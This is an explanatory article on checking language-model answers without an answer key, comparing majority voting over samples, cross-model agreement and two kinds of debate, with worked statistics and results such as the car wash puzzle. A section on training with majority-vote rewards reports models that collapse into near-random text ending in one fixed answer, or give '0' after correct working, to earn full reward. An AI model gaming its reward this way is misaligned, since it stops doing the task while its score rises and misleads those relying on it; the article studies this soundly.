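# Debate and independent-sampling agreement as checks on language model answers, and when each fails

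## The task: deciding whether to accept an answer without an answer key

A large language model will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Developers can test a model against a list of correct answers, but users rarely have one, since someone who already knew the answer would have little reason to ask. Researchers have developed two kinds of checks for this situation. In one, models produce several answers without seeing one another's, and a person checks whether the answers agree. In the other, models read and respond to one another's arguments, either to settle on a joint answer or to persuade a separate judge.

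A puzzle that spread online in early 2026 shows how differently these checks can behave. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through his company, Opper, whose software routes requests to many providers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered "walk". Suppose a person has that answer and cannot see what is wrong with it.

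The simplest check is to ask again. An *independent sample* is an answer that a model produces without seeing any other answer to the same question. *Self-consistency* means sampling one model several times and taking the most frequent final answer, or majority vote. Wunderlich ran every model ten times. GPT-5 answered "drive" in seven of ten runs, so a vote would have given the right answer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 split five to five, which produces no majority but suggests that its answers to this question are unreliable. GPT-5.2 answered "walk" all ten times, so resampling it would have made a person more confident in a wrong answer.

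Asking other models tests *cross-model agreement*, which is whether different models, asked separately, give the same answer. On this question the majority was wrong, with 42 of the 53 models answering "walk" on the first run. A later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, included newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 36 of the 49 that voted still chose walking. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose to drive. When several samples or several models give the same wrong answer, they have a *shared error*. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, trace this one to what they call salience bias, in which the stated distance leads models to compare walking with driving and overlook what the errand requires. The models often turn out to have the relevant knowledge when the experimenters remove the misleading framing. This kind of error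 makes vote counting less reliable, because the same number in the prompt pushes many models toward the same wrong answer.

The person could also let the models read one another's answers. In a four-model session, also published as Opper's *I want to wash my car*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 switched to "drive" after seeing the other responses, and all four models ended with the right answer. One session is weak evidence, but it shows how a single good argument can persuade other models.

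Or two models could argue before a judge. One would defend walking, citing distance and fuel, and the other would point out that the car would still be at home. A judge who had missed this would probably see it at once, but one of the models has to raise it. If the rules assign a model to each answer, one must defend driving. If the second model is free to agree with the first, it may well do so, given the poll results, and the judge will hear no objection.

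### Why one prompt gives several answers

Claude Opus 4.8 initially gave the wrong answer in the four-model session but chose "drive" in the larger poll. Differences in the prompt may explain part of this, but a model can also give conflicting answers to the same prompt, as GPT-5 did.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how likely the model is to draw less probable tokens. The software divides each score s by the temperature T, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(s/T). If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 84% and 16% at 0.5, and about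 60% and 40% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most probable token every time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

People who want varied samples therefore keep the temperature above zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range. But temperature only spreads the samples over answers the model was already likely to give. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a pilot study, ran a version of the car-wash question 20 times per condition on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a temperature of 0.7. The model still defaulted to walking when the prompt provided no reasoning structure.

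Most of these checks also rely on a distinction between the *reasoning chain*, the working that a model writes out on the way to an answer, and the *final answer*. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a word problem about a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems. One copy of the model worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answered 595. Another set up the wrong equation, tried a few values for the number of rubies, settled on 40 and answered 225. A reader needs the reasoning chains to see where the second copy went wrong, because the final answers show only that the two copies disagree.

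Self-consistency compares only final answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used a program to extract whatever followed the words "The answer is" and count the results. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same extraction step. This is easy for a number or a multiple-choice letter but hard for an essay. Wang and colleagues note that open-ended text needs a further way to decide whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

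Counting votes also ignores bad reasons. In Opper's poll, GPT-5.4 pro's answer was to drive, because walking 50 metres would take too long and tire the walker. That vote counts as much as one based on where the car was.

### Two procedures called debate

The word "debate" covers two procedures with different aims, and a reader who mixes them up will draw the wrong lessons from the experiments.

In *multi-agent debate*, models read one another's answers, revise their own over one or more rounds, and then usually vote. The aim is a better answer from the group. Du and colleagues asked each copy of a model to answer alone, then pasted the other copies' responses into its prompt, asked for an updated answer, and repeated the step. A change from a wrong answer to the right one during a debate is a *recovery*, and a change from right to wrong is a *loss*.

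In *judged debate*, models argue about an answer before a separate judge, human or model, who decides. The aim is to help a judge who knows less than the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses a common arrangement in which two debaters must each defend one of two opposing statements. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a *proposer* gives an answer and defends it, a *critic* says whether it agrees and why, and the judge rules on the proposer's answer.

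The usual baseline for judged debate is *consultancy*, in which one model argues to the judge for one answer, unopposed. Carro and colleagues assign the consultant its answer, right or wrong, and let the judge ask it questions. Elasky and colleagues instead have the consultant defend an answer it produced itself. They prefer this because a consultant that must argue for an answer it would not endorse is a weak baseline, which makes debate look better than it should.

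Multi-agent debate is designed for models to revise their answers, whereas in the original design for judged debate, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), an agent that abandons its line of argument concedes and loses. So an experiment in which three models talk one another out of a correct answer has found a problem with revision, and it gives little evidence about whether a judge can choose between two sides that hold their positions. It is no safer to apply results from judged debate to multi-agent debate. Some of the gains in judged debate come from experiments where the debaters could quote a passage that the judge could not see, and Elasky and colleagues observe that the advantage weakens once the judge can read it too. The models in multi-agent debate all start from the same question, so they have no hidden passage to quote.

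The two purposes of debate are hard to keep separate in the literature. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, and Elasky and colleagues distinguish them, but *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) uses "multi-agent debate" for both and mentions "multi-agent deliberation" as an occasional name for the answer-improving kind. The debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each side an answer to defend and has a judge decide, despite the paper's title. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, treats a judge as one way for a group to reach a decision, alongside voting and consensus. This is a reasonable way to classify group decisions, but it obscures whether the judge could have assessed the answer without help. To identify a debate's purpose, it is safer to look at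 who makes the final decision and what the experimenters compared it with than to rely on the paper's title.

Both procedures can end in a *stalemate*, with the sides still holding different answers. Tillmann notes that nearly all systems stop after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the sides agree. Judged debate can also fail because of an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false claim. The argument has a flaw, but no participant can feasibly locate it, even if one of them knows it exists.

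Judged debate is the oldest of these methods. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. According to Quanta Magazine, language models were then too weak to try it, so the three researchers relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment with images. They intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, which could then answer without debating. Staging a debate to check a single answer is therefore a different use of the idea. Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency in 2022, based on the intuition that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. Du and colleagues, at MIT and Google, followed with multi-agent debate in 2023. They described the 2018 proposal as the most similar earlier work and noted that it leaves the assessment to humans.

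### Choosing an answer and flagging an error

A check can be used to choose a better answer or to warn that the current one is wrong, and the same votes can work well for one purpose and badly for the other. Most models in the 49-model poll on the car wash question chose the wrong answer. The poll was still fairly useful as a warning, because 13 dissenting votes on such a simple question are a good reason to look again.

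The measure for choosing is *accuracy*, the share of final answers that are right. Each recovery in a debate raises accuracy, and each loss lowers it by the same amount. Over 100 questions, a debate with nine recoveries and five losses adds four percentage points. A debate with four recoveries and no losses adds the same amount, although the first debate turned five right answers into wrong ones.

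Evaluating warnings requires other measures. Suppose a person asks a model 100 questions, keeps the first answer to each, and draws two more samples per question. Someone with the answer key later finds that 80 of the first answers were right and 20 were wrong. The table groups these invented results by how much the three samples agreed. It measures their disagreement as *vote entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples that gave each answer.

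| The three samples | Vote entropy | First answer wrong | First answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 0 bits | 6 | 68 |
| Split two to one | 0.92 bits | 9 | 10 |
| All differ | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 20 | 80 |

If the person flags every answer whose samples were not unanimous, they flag 14 of the 20 wrong answers, so the rate of *errors caught* is 70%. They also flag 12 of the 80 right answers, a *false alarm* rate of 15%. Flagging an answer only when all three samples differ cuts the false alarm rate to 2.5% but catches only a quarter of the errors.

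*AUROC* summarizes the signal's performance without choosing between the two rules. It is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and vote entropy ranks the equivalent of 1,256 correctly after counting ties as half, for an AUROC of 0.785. The six wrong answers on which all samples agreed lower the figure because no threshold can separate these shared errors from the 68 right answers in the same row.

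Accuracy is a poor measure of a warning rule. The first rule judges 82 of the 100 answers correctly, but a rule that never flags anything judges 80 correctly and catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues had the same problem with judges. Consultancy inclines a judge to side with the proposer, and accuracy can reward a judge who gives the same verdict every time, so they report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and on wrong answers. In their paper, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the judge endorsed, which in error detection would be a missed error rather than a false alarm.

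### Accept, reject or escalate

After the check, the person can accept the answer, reject it, or *escalate*, which means passing the question to a check that uses more resources or to someone who can find out the answer.

In the invented example, six of the 74 unflagged answers are wrong, so accepting only those answers gives an error rate of about 8%, compared with 20% for accepting every answer. Of the 26 flagged answers, 14 are wrong, so rejecting them all would also throw away 12 good ones. It is therefore better to escalate flagged answers than to reject them, provided that the next check costs less than a mistake would.

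Six errors in 74 unflagged answers is acceptable for someone choosing a dinner recipe but too many for a pharmacist checking doses. She should check even unanimous answers with a method that does not depend on the same model, because samples can agree on a wrong answer, as when all ten runs of GPT-5.2 said to walk to the car wash.

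## Sampling one model several times and taking the vote

Self-consistency is the easiest check to set up because it needs only the model that gave the first answer. It selects the answer the model gives most often, which on the car wash question would have been right for GPT-5 and wrong for GPT-5.2.

### From prompt to winning answer

The person sends the same prompt several times, each in a new conversation that doesn't contain the earlier answers. The prompt should also specify the format of the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, told their models to end with the answer in curly brackets, as in "{final answer: 123}", so that a program could find it.

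Published experiments use between three and 128 samples per question. Another option is to sample in small batches until the answers agree strongly or the budget runs out. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, cites a 2023 method of this kind that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. Sampling in batches takes longer than drawing all the samples in parallel, so *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) proposes starting all the samples at once and stopping the unpromising ones early.

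Choi and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 and used *nucleus sampling*, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability. They set that share to 90%. This excludes very improbable tokens even at a high temperature.

Next, the person or a program extracts each final answer and puts it in a common form, because a program that compares characters would count "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" as three different answers. Some samples contain no usable answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) dropped these before counting, removing 0.5% of samples from one model and 1.4% from another. If the share were much larger, the vote would depend on which samples happened to follow the format.

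Counting the votes can produce a tie even with an odd number of samples, since five can split two, two and one. Bahuguna broke ties by choosing the alphabetically first of the tied letters, which is harmless over a whole benchmark. Someone with a single question is better off treating a tie as no answer yet, and either sampling more or escalating.

Free-text answers must be grouped by meaning before they are counted. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) describes two earlier approaches. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) grouped answers that meant the same, using a model that judges whether one text implies another. Universal Self-Consistency skips the grouping and has the language model pick the most coherent candidate. Both replace exact matching with a model's judgement, which can be wrong. Loose grouping may count "5 mg daily" with "5 mg twice daily", while overly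 strict grouping can split the right answer into several small groups and let a wrong one win. For news summaries, Choi and colleagues did not vote and reported the score of the best single summary.

### Why the most common answer is often right

The oldest result on this question comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if jurors choose between two verdicts, and each is independently right with the same probability p above one half, a majority is right more often than a single juror. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. If p is below one half, a majority is right less often than a single juror, and a large jury is almost certain to be wrong.

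A language model usually has more than two possible answers, so the right one can win with well under half of the votes. Theorem 1 of Choi and colleagues covers this case. Let K be the number of possible answers, N the number of independent samples, and Δ the margin, meaning the probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. If the right answer is the most probable one and N is greater than K/Δ², the vote picks it with a probability of at least

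1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The probability that the vote picks the right answer approaches 1 as N grows, even if the right answer is improbable, as long as it is more probable than any other answer. The proof compares the observed vote shares with the underlying probabilities. For a rival to tie with the right answer, the two answers' vote shares must deviate from their probabilities by a combined total of at least Δ, the gap in probability between the right answer and its closest rival. A standard inequality gives an upper bound on the probability of a deviation that large, and the bound shrinks with each added sample.

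Suppose a question has four options, and a model picks the right one 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A vote of five samples, with ties broken at random, is right about 51% of the time, and a vote of several hundred is almost always right. Halving the margin Δ quadruples the threshold K/Δ².

The bound is very loose for the numbers of samples people usually draw. In this example K/Δ² is 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a vote of five. Even when a model is right 90% of the time and has only one rival answer, the guarantee for five samples is 6.8%, although the true figure is 99.1%. Choi and colleagues give a second bound for answers with a probability above one half, 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²), which yields about 80% in the same case. Theorem 1 is useful for showing which answer a vote approaches as samples are added, but it is a poor basis for choosing between five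 samples and ten.

### Random error and systematic error

For repeated samples from one model, independence is the safer of the theorem's two assumptions, because each run starts from the same prompt with a fresh random draw. The other assumption, that the model gives the right answer more often than any other, is the one that fails in practice.

In a hypothetical set of questions, each sample has a 0.9 probability of being right on 80% of the questions. On the other 20%, each sample has a 0.2 probability of being right and a 0.8 probability of giving one particular wrong answer.

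| Samples in the vote | Right on the easy 80% | Right on the hard 20% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 80.3% |
| Infinitely many | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

All of the gain comes from the easy questions, where voting over five samples cuts the error rate from 10% to under 1%. On the hard questions, where the error is systematic, voting lowers accuracy because the majority is usually wrong, while a single sample has a one in five chance of being right. Beyond five samples, almost no random error remains to be removed, but the vote gets even fewer hard questions right, so overall accuracy falls back toward 80%.

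The 76% average covers two kinds of questions, and only on one kind is each sample more likely to be right than wrong, as Condorcet's theorem requires. Putting the average into the theorem predicts that a vote of five will be right 91% of the time, but this treats all the questions alike. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction, between a finite set of samples missing the model's most probable answer by chance and that answer itself being wrong. Even a five-to-nothing vote doesn't show which kind of question the model was answering.

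### How much voting gains in practice

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a vote of 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B in 2022 from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) takes this jump as a sign that the model's mistakes were close to independent across samples. That can be only partly true, because the vote was still wrong on about a quarter of the questions, and with 40 samples, chance should explain few of those errors.

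Accuracy does not always rise with the number of samples, although the guide also claims that it does. The invented example above is a counterexample, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which the accuracy of the vote rose and then fell.

Voting improves stronger models less on the same kinds of tests. Loo tried up to 20 samples with Google's Gemini 2.5 models in late 2025. Flash-Lite, the smaller model, gained 0.4 percentage points on 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. That gain amounts to about one question. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Flash-Lite improved up to about ten samples and declined slightly beyond 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

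Loo concludes that such gains rarely justify 15 or 20 times the cost. That is fair for most uses, but going from 98% to 99.6% removes four out of five errors, and the pharmacist checking doses might pay for that. Loo also had a second model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so some of the gain, or some of Flash-Lite's decline, may come from that model.

On hard questions, though, voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most of the questions. Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The vote raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Qwen's largest loss on a single question was 47 percentage points, and on a few others it gained as much as 66.

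The share of questions harmed can make the harm seem worse than it is, because it counts every decline, even on a question that the model got right 5% of the time and the vote never did. A model that is right about a third of the time will also favour a wrong answer on most questions, which is when the theory predicts that voting will do harm. Both models are small and fairly old. Bahuguna also tried to test three models built for extended reasoning, but could not evaluate them on hosted services with a small budget. The study therefore cannot show how often a 2026 frontier model would favour a wrong answer.

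Voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, and the balance varies by subject. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, taking the majority vote of five answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81% to 99% on arithmetic but only from 78.7% to 79.4% on professional medicine. This difference would be expected if arithmetic slips are mostly random and gaps in medical knowledge are not.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated how well an ideal rule could choose between one sample and a vote of five, using models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. In all 12 comparisons, the rule was more accurate than always voting, with 23% to 30% of the computation. It uses the answer key, though, so it shows only how much could be gained by knowing when to vote. Bahuguna tried a rule that doesn't need the answer key: draw eight samples, accept the leading answer if it has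 at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise go on to 64. For Qwen, this used 63% as many samples as always drawing 64 and matched its accuracy, so it reduced computation without catching more mistakes.

### Alternatives to a plain count

Researchers have tried to improve on a plain vote count by using information that the count leaves out. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes methods that weight each vote by the model's stated confidence, score answers by the probability the model assigned them, or draw more samples for questions that look difficult.

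Sakai and colleagues proposed a more elaborate scheme in June 2026, based on delegation. They draw 128 samples per question, divide them into 16 groups of eight, and take the most common answer in each group. If a group's samples agree, most of its weight stays on that answer. If they are divided, most of its weight moves to groups with similar written reasoning, with similarity calculated from numerical representations of the reasoning chains. Groups that receive weight pass some of it on by the same rule until all of it has settled on answers.

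On one philosophy question, ten groups had a wrong answer and six had the right one. The ten reached their answer through unrelated reasoning, while the six used similar reasoning. More than half of the weight transferred from the ten groups went to the six, and the right answer won 8.94 to 7.06.

Sakai and colleagues also derive a condition for when a minority wins. Suppose k groups back the leading answer and m back its rival, with n groups in total. Let r be the ratio of the weight a side gives away to the weight it keeps, and λ the share of its given-away weight that crosses to the other side. Under the simplifying assumption that all groups on a side behave alike, the minority wins if

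n(r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > k − m,

where 1 marks the majority and 2 the minority. For the philosophy question the left side is 5.43 and the right side is 4. The condition predicted the outcome on 96.5% of the questions that were not close to unanimous.

This inequality doesn't depend on which answer is correct. On an engineering question where the groups tied seven to seven, the model was more consistent when it chose the wrong answer, so delegation selected that answer. The method lets a minority answer win when the reasoning behind it is coherent, but it doesn't protect against wrong answers that are also coherently reasoned.

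Delegation's overall advantage is small. With Qwen3-1.7B on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, delegation was right 42.2% of the time and the majority vote 40.7%. On questions where the vote was not close to unanimous, delegation corrected 366 wrong majority answers and replaced 185 right ones with wrong answers. The comparison also favours delegation somewhat, because the majority baseline counts the votes of the 16 groups instead of the 128 samples. The baseline also scores every tie as wrong, so some of delegation's gain must come from breaking ties. For a person with five samples, a plain majority vote is still the sensible default.

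### When the majority answer becomes the reward

Developers also use votes to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring mathematics answers normally requires an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a vote. They drew 64 answers to each test question and treated the most common one as correct. They gave matching answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and trained the model on 32 of the 64 answers.

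The method works when the model is already reasonably suited to the task. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA Diamond. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 21 percentage points on MATH-500 but only 0.3 on SynLogic, a reasoning benchmark where it had started at 1.5%.

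Training can work even when many of the voted labels are wrong, because a wrong label can still give most samples the correct reward. At the start of the AIME experiment, the vote picked the right answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". If the right answer is 12 and the vote picks 7, samples that answered 3 or 9 still correctly get a reward of 0. The model's early answers were so scattered that most wrong ones didn't match the wrong label either. However, the 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards are, because most of the correct ones are zeros. Whenever the label is wrong, every sample that gets a reward of 1 is also wrong.

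Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training adjusts the same parameters for many questions at once, and they found that a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels do little damage if they push the parameters in unrelated directions, because their effects cancel out across the batch. To test this, the researchers reversed some of the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and compared the resulting update with the original, using a measure that equals 1 when the two point the same way. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the measure at about 1. Reversing 20% by a single rule based on response length cut it to 0.29, and at 31% it turned negative, meaning training would have pushed the model away from right answers.

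Errors with a common cause should therefore be the dangerous ones, and the car wash mistake, in which a stated distance misleads many models, may well be one. Even without such errors, training on true answers worked better than training on votes. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways and measured the accuracy of 64-sample votes on MATH-500. Training on votes raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, and training on true answers raised it to 84.5%.

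Longer training can go badly wrong, because the reward measures agreement, and a model's answers can agree without being right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a given question, rewarding the most probable answer drives its probability toward 1 whether or not it is right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed the extreme case when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 32 samples per question. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained with the answer key. Its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then its accuracy on other tests collapsed while its reward rose sharply. By then it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

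In another case, the model's reasoning was still correct but its final answer was wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model worked out the correct 68.4 grams and then gave "0" as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel. All of its samples gave "0", so each earned the full reward.

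Two remedies bring back some of the independent checking that the vote was meant to replace. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to find when accuracy peaks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added checks by an external tool to the vote, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.8% when trained on votes alone.

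Training on votes weakens self-consistency as a check on answers. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of single samples on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points but that of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6, so voting then added much less to the accuracy of a single sample. Agreement among samples also rose more than accuracy on the training questions, where the gap between how often samples matched the majority and how often they were right grew from 9 percentage points to 15. When the model was trained with the answer key instead, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points.

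## Asking different models, and how far they share errors

A second model can expose a mistake that the first one repeats, but only if it gets the question right or gives a different wrong answer. On the car wash question, most models failed in the same way.

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. A person accepts an answer when both models give it and escalates the question when they disagree. If the models err independently and pick among the three wrong options at random, they are both right on 64% of the questions and share a wrong answer on 1.3%, so only 2% of the accepted answers are wrong.

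Suppose the models tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12% of them instead of 4%, and that they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They are both right on 72% of the questions and share a wrong answer on 7.2%, so 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. That is still much better than the 20% error rate of either model alone, but more than four times what the person would expect from independent models. Failing on the same questions and choosing the same wrong answer both raise this figure, and many studies measure only one of them.

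### How correlation limits averaging

The mathematics is simplest for numerical estimates, which a person can average. Suppose each of N estimates has an error with variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average is

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

With a correlation of 0 this is σ²/N, so the error shrinks steadily as estimates are added. With a correlation of 1 it is σ², and averaging achieves nothing. Dividing σ² by the expression gives the number of independent estimates that would do equally well:

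N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Five estimates with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied this formula to Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10,000 for a true value of 1,000 has an error of +1.

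Each model answered each question about 350 times, so the researchers could split every error into the model's average error on that question and the single answer's deviation from that average. The deviations were almost perfectly independent, as the theory requires, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032 for answers drawn together. But the answers scattered around the wrong value, and the model's average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variance in its errors.

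Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across the questions, so 30 such answers carry as much information as 1.10 independent ones. Errors in answers from different models were less correlated, at 0.591, but 30 of those answers still carry only as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

Averaging out the random scatter makes the comparison starker. The mean errors of two models on the same questions correlated at 0.827 on average across 105 pairs of models. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate that figure, and three calculations that limit their influence gave 0.64 to 0.67. The models also share a tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Removing that trend left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69, so most of the correlation must have another source.

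All 15 models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning and capped answers at 1,024 tokens. A frontier model that reasons at length before giving an estimate might make different mistakes.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests show whether models that get the same question wrong also choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards, one from HuggingFace with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two answers matched on questions both got wrong.

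When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced a match 12.7% of the time on HuggingFace, where most questions have nine wrong options, and a third of the time on Helm, where every question has three. These figures don't measure how often both models fail, because they cover only questions that both got wrong.

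More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and architectures. So although better models make fewer errors, the errors that remain are harder to expose by comparing answers. Part of the pattern may come from the questions, though. Strong models rarely miss easy ones, so the questions that two strong models both miss probably include more traps and more mistakes in the answer key.

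Comparing shared errors with random choice can also overstate how similar models are, because even models that aren't especially similar will choose the same wrong option if it is tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models. They tested 38 models, including some from 2026 such as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and asked each question five times.

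Their corrected measure is 0 if two models share wrong answers no more often than expected and 1 at the maximum. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for those least alike, so even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than tempting wrong options could explain. The correction matters most when choosing a second model. Switching models won't help if nearly every model picks the same tempting wrong option, but the shared errors above that baseline depend on the pair.

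A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked ten such questions about each of 300 writing systems, for example whether a script runs from right to left. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 answered all 3,000, with accuracies between 74.5% and 81.5%. All four contradicted the reference database on 172 questions. If their errors had been independent at those rates, all four would have been wrong on only about five.

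### Where shared errors come from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common online can reach all of them. Fukui explains the models' shared errors about writing systems this way. The models tended to attribute features of famous scripts, such as a religious use or an origin in pictures, to little-known ones, and outsiders wrote much of the available text about the little-known scripts. The explanation is plausible, but the study examined only the models' answers, not their training data.

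Popular misconceptions are the best-known example of errors that models share. The TruthfulQA benchmark (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) asks questions, in 38 categories, on which many people hold false beliefs. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) describes it as a test of whether models avoid such beliefs. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version offers false but plausible options alongside the right one. Although the benchmark dates from an earlier generation of models, it still illustrates why models from companies that have never shared code can make the same errors, because those models learned from the same mistaken people.

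Models that share a developer or architecture also tend to share more errors. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, pairs that shared neither gave the same wrong answer to roughly 40% of the questions both got wrong. This rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs with the same developer and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. But Fortuna and Bertalanič found no detectable difference in shared errors between same-family pairs and other pairs on Fermi questions, so the size of this effect seems to depend on the task.

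Models from different companies may not have been developed independently. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public statement connecting the two models. On those questions, comparing the models' answers would almost never have revealed the error.

Different models sometimes give the same wrong answer because of something in the question, like the stated distance in the car wash puzzle. In a multiple-choice question, the cause may be an option that matches the result of a common mistake, such as forgetting to halve a number.

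Finally, if the answer key is wrong and the models are right, an experiment will record a unanimous error where there was none. In Fukui's study, 75 of the 172 unanimous errors came from one question, whether the script is "used for religion". The key's answer was no in every case, but informed people could disagree about many of them. For instance, the database classes the traditional Mongolian script as secular because religion is not its main use, although the question didn't ask about main use.

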